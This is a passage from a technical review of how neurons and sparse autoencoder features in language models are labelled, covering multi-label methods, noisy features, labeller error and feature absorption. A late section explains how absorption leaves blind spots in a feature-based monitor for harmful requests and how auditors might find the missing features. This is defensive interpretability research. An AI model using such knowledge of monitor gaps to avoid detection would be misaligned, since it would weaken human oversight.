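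Each draft then goes through up to five rounds of revision. In each round, GPT-4o proposes eight new wordings, and another model predicts the neuron's activations from each one. The wording whose predictions correlate best with the real activations on held-out texts is kept, and GPT-4o receives the earlier scores when it writes the next set.

Liu and colleagues applied this to the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of 12 layers, four each from Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. Neurons received an average of 4.5 to 5.5 labels in the Llama layers and 2.2 to 2.5 in the layers of the other two models. Revision raised the correlation by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer. In layer 5 of Llama, for example, it rose from 0.45 to 0.51.

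Revising the labels consistently improves NeuronScope's scores. The version without revision uses the same groups, however, so the comparison can't show whether several labels are better than one. Some of the gain may also come from choosing among up to 40 wordings, if the same texts were used to choose the wording and to compute the reported scores.

For one neuron that the paper follows from start to finish, the method kept two versions of one candidate meaning and lost another. The neuron ends up with six labels, all about programming. One is about the "#" that begins a Python comment, and another is about the start of a comment line, which is nearly the same thing. GPT-4o's original descriptions also mentioned words such as "Calculate" and "Compute", but none of the six labels does.

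A third label for this neuron mentions empty or oddly placed double curly brackets. Elsewhere in the paper, such brackets mark the active tokens in the snippets. The label may therefore describe marks that the researchers added for the labeller and that were not in the network's input.

### Whether SAE features have solved the problem

If SAEs worked perfectly, each feature would stand for one concept, and each concept would have one feature. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, call the ideal a basis of atomic interpretable units, in which the features also cover all the concepts, none goes unused, and only a few are active at once.

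They evaluated more than 600 SAEs and argue that the usual averages hide a problem, because they give every feature equal weight. Some features account for far more of a model's activity than others. Zhang and Wang define a feature's dominance on an input $x$ as its share of the total activation:

$$\rho_i(x)=\frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$. They then average this over many inputs. In the median SAE, the ten most frequently active features supplied 7.8% of the total activation, and in some SAEs they supplied more than 30%, out of dictionaries with thousands of entries.

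Their test also tries to prevent incomplete labels from scoring well, as they can on random texts. In their example, a feature fires only on Socrates and on Los Angeles, and a label that mentions only Socrates gets perfect accuracy on texts that contain neither. This is less of a problem for Paulo and colleagues' detection test, because some of the activating texts would be about Los Angeles.

In Zhang and Wang's test, a language model reads 20 top-activating snippets and writes a label of at most 15 words. Using only that label, it then ranks three new snippets, one each with high, medium and low activation. Guessing gives the right order one time in six.

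The rankings were right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest. This difference is small but statistically clear, and it appeared in 65.2% of SAEs. It was larger in some designs, such as SAEs that keep only the $k$ largest activations, where it was 5.1 percentage points, and absent in two of the seven designs. The difference persisted when the researchers allowed longer labels and when they compared features that fire equally often.

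A lower ranking score does not prove that a feature has several meanings. The label might identify the right concept but not indicate how strongly the feature responds, or the concept might not fit into 15 words. Zhang and Wang acknowledge in an appendix that the score cannot show how many concepts a feature represents.

Their experiment with artificial data is better evidence on that point. They built the data from 128 known concepts, trained 105 SAEs on it, and compared each feature directly with the concepts, without using labels. For each feature, they measured the gap between its correlations with the best-matching and second-best concepts. In 71 of the 105 SAEs, this gap was significantly smaller for the dominant features, so they were less clearly tied to one concept.

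The dominant features were also more redundant. Zhang and Wang count two features as redundant if their directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, which means they add similar things to the model's activity. In the median SAE, a feature in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active feature.

Even accurate labels can mislead a reader into thinking that two features have different jobs when their effects are similar. In one SAE, one feature fires on "the" and another on possessives, and they rarely fire together. But when the researchers added each feature's direction to the model's activity in a set of test prompts, both usually made the word "aim" more likely.

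SAEs have probably still reduced the problem. By PRISM's measure, the Gemma features had the most similar labels of the four groups of units in every layer tested. Zhang and Wang's results suggest that polysemantic features remain and are somewhat more common among the features that matter most to someone analysing the model. Most of their SAEs came from models with fewer than three billion parameters, though they found the same difference in ranking accuracy in some larger models.

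### Separate meanings or one concept in pieces

Several labels will always appear to fit a feature better than one, because adding a label can only raise the set's recall. A separate label for every activating text would cover all of those texts but predict nothing about any others. A method that produces five plausible labels may therefore have found five meanings or split one unfamiliar concept into five parts.

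A GPT-2 Small feature in the PRISM paper seems to respond to the letters "ib" rather than to several separate topics. One of its labels is a person's name containing "ib", with a score of 0.89. Another is International Business Machines and cystic fibrosis, with a score of 0.99. These topics have little in common, but "IBM" and "fibrosis" both contain "ib". A third label, which scored only 0.58, covers financial institutions, people's names and medical scans. It could also fit the pattern if the bank were CIBC and the scan an MIBG scan, though this is a guess.

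PRISM's polysemanticity score can't detect such a case because it compares the meanings of the labels, and a technology company and a lung disease are very different in meaning. The feature for "buffer", "buff" and "Buffy" that Paulo and colleagues describe would cause the same problem, because its texts are about unrelated topics but share the letters "buff".

NeuronScope gives a similar example, a Llama neuron that an earlier method labeled as activating on Corvallis, Fort Collins, Auburn, Rolla, Pullman and other American towns, often near the name of a university. NeuronScope replaced this label with three: the token "Rolla", towns known for a notable institution, and any populated place in the world. Each of these includes the one before it, so they are hardly three meanings. Every town named in the earlier label has a university, and "American college towns" might describe the neuron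 better than any of the three.

The two explanations can be tested on new texts because they make different predictions. If the GPT-2 feature responds separately to IBM and to cystic fibrosis, it should fire on "International Business Machines" but not on "ribbon" or "Gibraltar". If it responds to the letters "ib", the reverse should happen. The test words have to be chosen carefully, since a model that processes "ribbon" as a single token may not treat the letters inside it as a unit. Someone also has to think of the shared letters before running this test, and until then the feature will still look polysemantic.

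Interventions can test whether a model uses the information a neuron carries about each concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, counts a neuron as polysemantic only if it is strongly active for two distinct concepts and interventions on it affect the model's behaviour for both. Removing the invented neuron's activation would therefore have to change the model's predictions about chess in chess texts and about knitting in knitting texts. If only the chess predictions changed, the neuron would carry information about knitting that the model doesn't use. But applying this definition requires already knowing that the two concepts are distinct. A feature for the letters "ib" could affect what the model writes about both IBM and fibrosis, and so pass the test as if it had two meanings.

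A method for finding several meanings also needs testing on units whose number of meanings is known. Using artificial data like Zhang and Wang's, researchers could build some units that respond to one broad concept and others that respond to two unrelated ones, then check whether the method tells them apart. Neither PRISM nor NeuronScope has reported such a test. Without one, it is safer to read a multi-part label as a list of contexts in which a unit has been active than as a count of its meanings. Such a list still helps people find features, since a search for knitting would now return the chess neuron.

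## Features whose activating texts show no clear pattern

Some features fire on texts that seem to have nothing in common, so even a list of several meanings would not describe them. *DECODE* calls this noisy activation. In the paper's case study, three researchers experienced in interpretability used a visual tool to sort all 16,384 features of one SAE. They judged whether each feature's labels were good and, if not, whether the problem lay in the feature or the labeller. By their count, noisy activation affected nearly half of the features.

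### How three experts sorted 16,384 features

The SAE reads layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B, about three quarters of the way through the model. For each feature, the tool showed 20 activating texts from Neuronpedia, five from each quarter of the activation range. It also showed three labels. Llama 3.1 70B wrote one from these 20 texts. The other two, by GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, came from Neuronpedia.

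Every label had a fuzzing score, a detection score and an embedding score. The embedding score uses a sentence encoder, as PRISM does, to measure how reliably the activating texts are closer in meaning to the label than other texts are, so it doesn't need a scorer.

In the first of three stages, the experts compared features with similar directions and set aside pairs that divided one concept arbitrarily, such as a pair in which one feature responded to words beginning with "sta" but not to "state". In the second, they decided whether each feature's labels fitted its texts and, if so, counted the feature as well explained.

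In a third stage, the experts sorted the remaining features into three kinds of failure. "Missed syntax" means the texts share a surface feature, such as a prefix, that is missing from the labels. "Missed context" means they share a topic or tone that is missing from the labels. "Noisy activation" means the texts share no coherent pattern. The paper attributes the first two to the labeller and the third to the SAE.

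Each expert spent about two hours on the task and sorted a few dozen cases by hand in each stage. A classifier trained on these decisions sorted the rest. In the second and third stages, it used only statistics about the feature's activations, its label scores and the agreement between its labels, not the texts.

| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 8,403 (51%) | 7,567 (46%) | 7,319 (45%) |
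| Noisy activation | 7,123 (43%) | 7,369 (45%) | 7,613 (46%) |
| Missed syntax | 70 (under 1%) | 1,187 (7%) | 820 (5%) |
| Missed context | 731 (4%) | 243 (1%) | 590 (4%) |
| Arbitrary split | 57 (under 1%) | 18 (under 1%) | 42 (under 1%) |

All three experts attributed most failures to the SAE. The two categories in which the labeller is at fault together cover only 5–9% of features, and the experts disagreed widely about how to divide those features between the two categories.

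To find out what human judgement added, the researchers also sorted the features with rules that used only their scores and the tool's default cutoffs. On a reference set of 233 features, the rules classified only 10% of the noisy features as noisy and 58% as well explained. The experts correctly identified 67–87% of the noisy features in their sessions. Keeping every feature that passed the default cutoffs would therefore mean keeping many whose texts had no pattern a person could find.

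### An ambiguous feature and a misleading hint

The first expert could not find a concept in the texts for feature 582. The tool grouped similar phrases from the three labels, and one group was headed "careful examination of records". This gave the expert a hypothesis to test. The expert reread the texts and found that some seemed to fit the phrase but several didn't, so the expert rejected the labels.

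The second expert tended to read the phrases before the texts. For feature 10361, the phrase was "missing", so the expert looked for that idea, found few matches and rejected the labels. In the third stage, the expert noticed wording such as "citation omitted" and changed the verdict to "well explained". The expert reversed two other verdicts in the same way. The other two experts, who looked for a pattern before reading the phrases, did not show this effect.

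*DECODE* attributes the reversals to anchoring, because reading "missing" first had narrowed what the expert looked for. The later verdict could also be anchored, since someone who expects absence can find some form of it in many texts. The labels' above-chance fuzzing and detection scores give the later verdict some support. New sentences about omitted things would be a better test, but the tool had no way to type them in, which the third expert had asked for.

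### How reliable the counts are

The experts each assigned a final category by hand to only 85 to 106 features, about 0.6% of the dictionary. Of the 279 assignments they made across the three sessions, 61 (22%) were "noisy activation". The share rose to 43–46% after the classifiers had sorted the remaining features, so the higher figure depends mainly on the classifiers. The 22% is not a better estimate, because the tool was designed to suggest borderline cases, and the hand-sorted features were therefore not a random sample.

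The classifiers did poorly on the reference set. Their decisions had macro-F1 scores of 0.23 to 0.29, while the experts' own decisions scored 0.60 to 0.65. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each category, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. The reference set consisted of features that at least one expert had sorted by hand, many of them chosen because they were difficult, so the classifiers may have done better on the thousands of other features.

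The reference set was one author's judgement, made after reading a category and a rationale from Claude Opus 4.8 for each feature. The paper does not claim that this set is the ground truth. The experts differed from one another mainly in how strictly they separated well-explained features from noisy ones. Across their sessions, they recognised only 55–75% of the features that the author considered well explained, so the count of noisy features may be too high.

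The nearly even split between success and failure may also partly reflect the tool's design. In the second stage, the tool rejected without inspection any feature whose average score fell below a cutoff, and the researchers had set the default cutoff so that the two outcomes would be roughly balanced.

The paper acknowledges that the "noisy" category may include polysemantic features, so even a perfectly reliable count would leave open what "noisy" means. A feature with two meanings would probably be recognisable from 20 texts, but one with seven would have only about three texts for each meaning, which could easily look like noise.

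Other features in this category may have a clear role in the model's output. Paulo and colleagues describe one in layer 32 of the same model, from a different SAE, that makes words associated with reputation more likely but whose inputs have no simple description. The label's detection score was 0.6. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) reports that late-layer features specialise in predicting output tokens, and layer 31 is fairly late. The highlighted tokens can also mislead an expert, because activations do not always show which input tokens caused a feature to fire, as *Circuit Insights* points out.

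"Noisy" therefore means that an expert, or a classifier imitating one, found no pattern in the evidence shown. The paper advises retraining the SAE instead of improving the labelling prompts. Retraining might help with features that really are incoherent, but it would be the wrong remedy for a feature that has a clear effect on the output and only needs a different kind of label.

### Is the feature or the labeller at fault?

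A separate error analysis attributes much more of the error to automatic labels. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write a label directly from a feature's direction, without any activating texts. The features came from SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B, and the training labels came from Neuronpedia. For features held out from training, GPT-4.1 mini rated how similar each new label was to Neuronpedia's on a scale from 0 to 1.

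The researchers then inspected 100 outputs that had received a 0. They attributed 43.5% of these scores to an ambiguous or wrong Neuronpedia label, 11% to mistakes by GPT-4.1 mini, and 18% to features that fire too rarely to characterise well. Only the remaining 27% or so were errors by the trained labeller.

One feature in this analysis has a clear pattern that the original labeller missed. It fires on phrases such as "rather than" and "not", but Neuronpedia's label was "technical terms and phrases related to computational or algorithmic processes". The trained labeller described it as phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts. That description fits much better, but it received a 0 because it disagreed with Neuronpedia's label.

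The 43.5% in this study measures something different from the 43–46% in *DECODE*, which is the share of all features that seemed to have no pattern. Li and colleagues' figure is the share of one labeller's worst-rated outputs for which the Neuronpedia label was at fault.

A rough calculation puts them on the same scale. The trained labellers based on small Llama models had average ratings of about 0.76. With that average, at most 24% of outputs can have received a 0, because even if all the others had received a 1, a larger share of zeros would pull the average lower. Poor labels in 43.5% of those cases would amount to

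$$0.435 \times 0.24 \approx 0.10$$

or at most about 10% of the features tested. *DECODE*'s experts blamed the labeller for 5–9%. The studies used different models, and more bad labels may be hidden among outputs with higher ratings, so the match should not be taken too seriously. But the two results do not contradict each other.

The categories in each study also affect how it explains failures. Li and colleagues had no category for a feature without a pattern, so they would have had to attribute such a case to a bad label, a labeller's error or rare activation. *DECODE* had no category for a pattern the expert missed, so a feature with a subtle pattern would probably be classed as noisy.

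A more direct way to measure how much of the problem comes from the labeller is to keep the features fixed and improve the labelling. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) did this in *FADE* with 1,000 features from an SAE on Gemma 2 2B. Their measures included clarity and purity. Clarity, like PRISM's description score, compares the feature's activation on texts written from the label with its activation on random texts. Purity is high if the texts that activate the feature most strongly contain the concept in the label.

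Average clarity rose from 0.43 to 0.57, and average purity from 0.60 to 0.69, when labels from a revised procedure replaced Neuronpedia's. The features had not changed, so the original labels must have been part of the reason the first scores were low. Some of the gain may be specific to these measures, though, because the researchers had used them to refine their prompts.

Further changes to the labelling had smaller effects. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-4o as the labeller raised clarity from 0.58 to 0.61, and increasing the number of examples from 15 to 50 raised it from 0.57 to 0.60. The remaining shortfall could come from the features themselves or from describing them by their top-activating texts.

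Combining measures can help locate a fault. One feature fires on the expression "under someone's belt" but was labeled "belt". Its purity was high and its clarity low, which suggests a coherent feature with an imprecise label. For another feature, the label captured the main concept but purity was low, which Puri and colleagues interpret as polysemanticity.

### Why the labeller finds a pattern anyway

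When the examples have nothing in common, the accurate answer is "no pattern", but researchers rarely give the labeller that option. For example, the instructions in two papers assume that a pattern exists. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), the labeller has to describe the concept or pattern that the feature detects. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025), it has to infer a characteristic common to the active tokens and state it in a single sentence.

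*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) uses a prompt to request the main pattern. The labeller may skip uninformative examples, as it may with Paulo and colleagues' prompt. If most examples are unrelated, the labeller can describe the few that happen to match.

Some will nearly always match. Suppose that there are 200 possible themes, each of which appears independently in 5% of all texts. The chance that a given theme appears in at least four of 20 random texts is about 1.6%. The chance that at least one of the 200 themes does so is

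$$1-(1-0.016)^{200} \approx 0.96$$

These numbers are invented, but they show how easily a labeller can find a recurring theme in unrelated texts. If it ignores the other 16 texts, the label will seem quite specific.

The labeller can also choose a phrase so broad that it fits almost anything. One of the labels that Paulo and colleagues present without selecting for quality begins "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts". It scored only 0.68 on detection and 0.56 on fuzzing. In their procedure, the labeller is supposed to label even features that have no simple interpretation, and low scores should then expose them. A reader who sees only the label gets no warning, and *DECODE*'s score-based rules show that the scores don't always provide one either.

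Newer models sometimes decline to label a feature. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) uses Claude Sonnet 5 with Delphi's prompts and counts the features for which the model refused to write a label. But a refusal doesn't necessarily mean that the model found no pattern, since models also refuse for other reasons.

A label's wording may hint at whether the feature has a clear pattern. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), GPT-5 read only the labels and had to predict which features would reappear when researchers trained the SAE again. The paper reports that the labels strongly reflected whether features reappeared. This is at best indirect evidence of noise, because an unstable feature can still have a clear pattern.

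### Agreement between labellers as evidence

If the examples share nothing, labellers that guess independently should produce different labels. *DECODE* uses this idea. It splits the three labels into phrases and groups the phrases that have similar meanings. Each phrase has a weight of one divided by the number of phrases in its label, so a long label counts no more than a short one. If $m_k$ labellers contributed to group $k$ and $W_k$ is the total weight of its phrases, the agreement score is

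$$S=\frac{1}{3}\sum_k \frac{m_k-1}{2}\,W_k$$

When each label is a single phrase, the score is 1 if all three labels have the same meaning, 1/3 if only two do, and 0 if all three differ.

Low agreement between labels justifies inspecting a feature, but it does not prove that the feature is noisy. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) notes that labels in ordinary language can be vague and inconsistent, so two labellers may describe the same pattern in words that an encoder does not recognise as equivalent. *DECODE*'s labellers also received different inputs, so one may have seen a part of the feature's range that another did not.

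High agreement is not conclusive either, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many models in pairs, using test questions that both models had got wrong. On one dataset, every pair gave the same wrong answer more often than the 12.7% expected from random guessing. More accurate models made more similar errors, so better labellers may not be more independent.

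Labelling a feature with models from different companies may not make their errors much more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that when language models judged which of two responses was better, judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. The study didn't test feature labels, but models labelling the same feature have a further reason to err together, because they all read texts selected by its activations. If those texts happen to share a theme unrelated to why the feature fires, all the models may name that theme.

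*DECODE*'s results cannot show how well low agreement between labels detects noisy features. The experts were told to look for low agreement when identifying these features, and the classifiers used agreement as an input, so some correlation was guaranteed. A better check would be to give the same three labellers random texts and calculate their agreement. If it were often 1/3 or more, two matching labels for a real feature would be very weak evidence of a clear pattern.

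## Features that miss part of what their label names

A feature can respond to a clear pattern and get the same label from every labeller, yet fail to activate on many texts that fit the label. The examples usually given to labellers can't reveal this fault, however many there are, because they never include the kinds of text that don't activate the feature. Scoring the label on random texts seldom reveals it either, as with the broad label "stop".

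### The "starts with S" feature and the word "short"

The best-documented cause of such gaps is feature absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some of the inputs the general one should cover. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (*A is for Absorption*, 2024) discovered it while looking for features that respond to a word's first letter. First letters make a good test because the right answer is known for every word.

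Researchers gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word, and recorded the model's activity at the new word. For each letter, they fitted a linear probe to this activity and picked the SAE feature that most resembled the probe. They tested both on held-out words. The features' F1 scores varied widely, and no SAE matched the probes. In SAEs with few active features per token, the chosen features seldom fired on words that didn't start with their letter, but they missed many that did.

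Feature 6510, in an SAE on layer 3, seems to detect words that start with "S". It has an F1 score of 0.81 and fires on most such words, but it doesn't fire on "short", even though the probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. Feature 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other forms of the word, fires instead.

Feature 1085 supplied the missing information about the first letter. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of 6510's, but it fired on "short" with about five times 6510's strength, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction to the model's activity. Setting 1085 to zero reduced the model's preference for "S" over other letters far more than zeroing any other feature did. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from 1085, zeroing the feature no longer had a significant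 effect.

The labels "words starting with S" and "the word 'short'" would both fit the texts that activate these features. A reader couldn't learn from either label that the second feature activates on "short" in place of the first.

Two features can also divide a concept harmlessly. In another of the SAEs, one feature fires on words starting with a lowercase "l" and another on words starting with a capital "L". Both are easy to find, and the boundary between them is clear. Absorption, by contrast, leaves a general feature with exceptions that no one would guess from its label.

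### Why training favours absorption

SAE training penalises activity, and absorption reconstructs the same input with less of it. Let $f_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $f_2$ the direction for everything else about "short", both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. The model's activity is then $f_1+f_2$ on "short" and, to keep the example simple, just $f_1$ on every other S-word. An SAE with two features can reconstruct both inputs exactly in either of these ways:

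| | Direction of feature 1 | Direction of feature 2 | Activations on "short" | Sparsity cost on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | $f_1$ | $f_2$ | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| Absorption | $f_1$ | $f_1+f_2$ | 0 and 1 | 1 |

On every other S-word, only feature 1 fires, and the sparsity penalty is 1 in both arrangements. Both reconstruct perfectly, but absorption has the lower total sparsity penalty, so training favours it.

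Training can also move gradually from one arrangement to the other. Chanin and colleagues let a share $\delta$ of $f_1$ move into feature 2, whose direction becomes $f_2+\delta f_1$. The encoder for feature 1 changes from $f_1$ to $f_1-\delta f_2$, so on "short" the activations are $1-\delta$ and 1. The reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)f_1 + (f_2+\delta f_1) = f_1+f_2$$

which is exact for every $\delta$ from 0 to 1. If $p_{11}$ is the probability of "short" and $p_{10}$ the probability of any other S-word, the average sparsity cost is

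$$p_{10} + p_{11}(2-\delta)$$

This falls steadily as $\delta$ rises, if "short" ever occurs. Each small step towards absorption lowers the loss, so gradient descent moves in that direction.

In the proof, feature 2's direction can grow longer than 1. If the SAE has to keep every direction at length 1, feature 2 needs an activation of $\sqrt{2}\approx 1.41$ to reconstruct "short". The reduction is smaller, but 1.41 is still less than 2.

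The researchers also produced absorption using artificial data with four known concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, an SAE with four features recovered all of them. The researchers then made one concept, present in 5% of inputs, occur only with another, present in 25%. The feature for the more common concept stopped firing whenever the rarer one was present. At these frequencies, the formula gives an average penalty of 0.30 without absorption and 0.25 with it.

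Absorption can be partial. When the strength of the common concept varied, its feature usually still fired alongside the rarer concept, but at about 0.22 instead of 1.00. Its activation also fell, to 0.67, when the rarer concept sometimes occurred alone. An auditor who ignores weak activations would miss some of these cases too. Switching to an SAE that keeps only the largest activations did not prevent absorption, because merging two features leaves room for another among those kept.

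A sparsity penalty can also favour losing the specific features. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, analyse this different outcome, which they also call absorption. Suppose that $k$ related concepts, such as kinds of fruit, are present at once, and that each combines a shared direction with a component of its own of size $\alpha$. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per active feature, separate features cost $\lambda k$ and leave no error. A single "fruit" feature costs $\lambda$ and leaves an error of $\alpha^2 k$, so it is cheaper when

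$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

A label such as "fruit" would then be accurate, but the SAE would not distinguish apples from pears. In the "short" example, the SAE keeps all the information, but the general label is wrong about part of what it names.

### How common absorption is

To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues looked for words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the features chosen for the letter. They then estimated how much each active feature affected the model's spelling. They counted a word as absorbed if the feature with the largest effect pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction and had a clearly larger effect than the next one. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words that the probe classified correctly.

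They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma 2 2B and some of their own for two other small models. Rates were higher in wider SAEs and in those with fewer active features, and they varied widely by letter. These rates are probably too low, because the measure leaves out partial absorption and cases where several features share the missing direction. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the letter information to the end of the prompt.

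First letters may be unusually prone to absorption, since any feature for a single word can absorb that word's first letter. Other concepts form hierarchies too. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) gives the example of an SAE that may learn one feature for India and another for Asia except India. It also describes a later version of the measure that uses each feature's contribution to the probe's direction instead of interventions, which makes results more consistent across layers. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the first-letter test to families of concepts.

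Chanin and colleagues concluded that changing an SAE's size or sparsity would not be enough to solve the problem. Later remedies change how the SAE is trained. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains small groups of features to reconstruct the input without the rest of the dictionary. A small group has little room for specific features such as "short", so its general features have to cover those cases. On artificial data, the Matryoshka version avoided the absorption that a standard SAE showed. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) disrupts the patterns of words occurring together in the training text, and reports consistently less absorption on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B.

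### Two features that divide words beginning with "sta"

Two features can each have a good label and still divide a concept arbitrarily. For example, one of the experts in *DECODE* compared eight snippets from feature 13143 with eight from feature 13256. Feature 13143 fired on words such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and feature 13256 fired only on "state". The expert concluded that 13143 covered every word beginning with "sta" except "state".

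The labels fitted when the expert looked at each feature separately. For example, "References to 'state'" is a good description of feature 13256. The gap in feature 13143 became visible only when the expert compared the features, because nothing in 13143's own snippets would lead a reader to ask about "state".

Eight snippets are limited evidence that 13143 never fires on "state". If "state" made up a third of the "sta" words in the corpus, eight random snippets would all omit it about 4% of the time, since $(2/3)^8 \approx 0.04$. Chance is a less likely explanation because a second feature, 13256, fires only on "state". Running a few sentences containing "state" through the SAE would settle whether 13143 fires on it. The pair looks like absorption, but showing that 13256 carries the "sta" information would require an intervention like the one on "short".

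The experts placed fewer than 1% of features in arbitrary pairs like this one, but that figure doesn't estimate how common absorption is, because by default the tool compared only features whose directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.40. It could easily have missed a pair like 6510 and 1085, whose similarities with the "starts with S" probe were about 0.6 and 0.12. If the probe's direction were all they shared, their similarity to each other would be $0.6\times0.12\approx0.07$.

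### Measuring sensitivity without a label

When texts written from a label fail to activate a feature, the label may be too broad or the feature may have gaps. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* tries to distinguish these cases without using the label. The researchers collected 15 snippets that activate a feature: ten top-activating ones and five sampled with a preference for strong activations. Each snippet included up to ten tokens on either side of the active one.

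The researchers gave GPT-4.1 mini these snippets with the active tokens marked, and told it to keep what the snippets had in common and vary only what differed among them. For a feature that fires on "resource" in texts about programming, the model wrote new lines of code and a question about setting up a resource directory. The researchers estimated each feature's sensitivity from ten such texts.

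In early trials, the researchers also put an automatic label in the prompt with the fifteen snippets. The new texts were then less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general or imprecise.

People rated 102 texts, without knowing their sources, to check whether features had failed to activate on texts that resembled their examples. The set contained 62 generated texts that had failed to activate a feature, 24 real texts that had activated one, and 16 texts written for a different feature. The raters judged 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the feature's examples, compared with 83% of the real activating texts, and judged only one of the 62 unrelated. Poorly generated texts therefore explain few of the misses, at least among the features in this check, all of which had high-scoring labels.

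The generated texts also were not simply copies of the examples. About 3% of them shared a run of five or more tokens with a given example, slightly below the rate for pairs of real examples.

A text can still look right to people but differ in a way that affects whether the feature activates. If a feature follows a narrow rule that no one notices in 15 snippets, the test will give it a low sensitivity score even though it behaves consistently. A better label might then exist, but the misses are the same for someone relying on the existing one.

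The most detailed results come from an SAE with about a million features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Most of the 2,061 features tested had high sensitivity, but scores ranged from 0 to 1. Of the 1,347 features with an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) fired on at most half of their generated texts, and 23 (2%) fired on at most a fifth. Sensitivity and interpretability scores had a correlation of only 0.24 across all the features tested, so a high interpretability score is limited evidence that a feature fires on everything its label names.

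With ten texts per feature, chance could explain some of the 82. A feature that fires on 80% of similar texts would fire on five or fewer of ten independent ones about 3% of the time. It would almost never fire on two or fewer, so chance is unlikely to explain the 23. Eight features with high-scoring labels fired on none of their texts. For three of these, the generated texts began with the words meant to activate the feature, which may have failed to fire because there was no earlier context.

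Sensitivity fell as SAEs became wider. In a family of public SAEs for the same layer, average sensitivity was 0.92–0.94 with about 65,000 features and 0.85–0.87 with about a million, so the average miss rate roughly doubled. The decline remained when the researchers adjusted for how often features fire.

They found the same decline in seven SAE designs trained on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, at widths from about 4,000 to 65,000. The seven included Matryoshka SAEs, which reduce absorption but still became less sensitive as width increased.

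These averages apply to fairly common features that need little context. The researchers excluded features with fewer than 15 activating snippets in two million tokens, and those that failed to fire on more than a tenth of their shortened snippets. These rules removed 51% of the features at the smallest width in the public family and 79% at the largest. The decline persisted when they changed the cutoff for shortened snippets, but the sensitivity of the excluded features is unknown.

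Absorption may account for part of the decline. Like low sensitivity, it is more common in wider SAEs and in those with fewer active features. But the researchers did not check whether another feature fired on the texts that the first one missed, so their results do not establish how many misses absorption caused.

### What a silent feature can tell an auditor

Suppose an auditor uses a feature labelled "harmful requests" to monitor a model, and the feature misses 14% of harmful requests. If it rarely fires on harmless requests, its failure to fire reduces the odds that a request is harmful by a factor of about seven. This assumes the feature misses every kind of harmful request equally often.

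Absorption breaks this assumption. Feature 6510 fails to activate on "short" because of the word itself, so its inactivity there doesn't indicate whether the word starts with "S". If a separate feature for requests about poisons had absorbed the general one, the general feature could be inactive on all of those requests, and watching a longer conversation about poisons would not help. An auditor who doesn't know which kinds of cases a feature misses should not treat its inactivity as evidence that the concept is absent.

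The information missing from one SAE feature may still be in another. An auditor who monitored both 6510 and 1085, for example, would catch the word "short". But the auditor first has to find the other feature, and its label may not help. A search for "harmful requests" could easily miss a feature labelled "toxic plants".

To find such features, the auditor needs labelled texts covering many kinds of harmful request, including kinds that never appear among the general feature's examples. The auditor can then fit a probe to the model's activity and collect the texts that the probe classifies correctly while the feature is silent. Chanin and colleagues suggest a way to find which features carry the concept in those texts. If $d$ is the probe's direction, $x$ the model's activity, and $z_i$ and $w_i$ the activation and direction of feature $i$, that feature's share of the concept is

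$$\frac{z_i\,(w_i\cdot d)}{x\cdot d}$$

Features with a large share are candidates for the monitor, and the auditor should test the whole group on new texts. The group may have to be large. In the first-letter experiments, adding the second "L" feature raised F1 by about 0.08, but each further feature added less than 0.01. A feature that has absorbed the letter for a single word can only help detect the letter in that word. Adding features can also cause false alarms, since a feature for toxic plants would also fire on gardening advice.

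Interventions on these features may have the same gaps. Chanin and colleagues tried to change which first letter the model named by switching off the feature for the real first letter and switching on the feature for another. This worked completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption would produce that result, because switching off feature 6510 has no effect on "short".

An auditor who has found the missing features already has a probe, which may detect the concept better than the features do, as probes did for first letters. A probe can, however, pick up information that the model doesn't use. SAE features are more useful for concepts that no one has collected examples of, but without examples the auditor has no direct way to find the cases a feature misses.

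## Labels tested on other datasets, languages and scripts

A labeller usually reads examples from a single collection of text, so the label may depend on that collection. To check, researchers can see whether a meaning that seems clear in one collection also appears in another. Researchers at Google did this with neurons in 2021, before language models wrote labels, and a 2026 study did it with SAE feature labels.

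### BERT neuron 221

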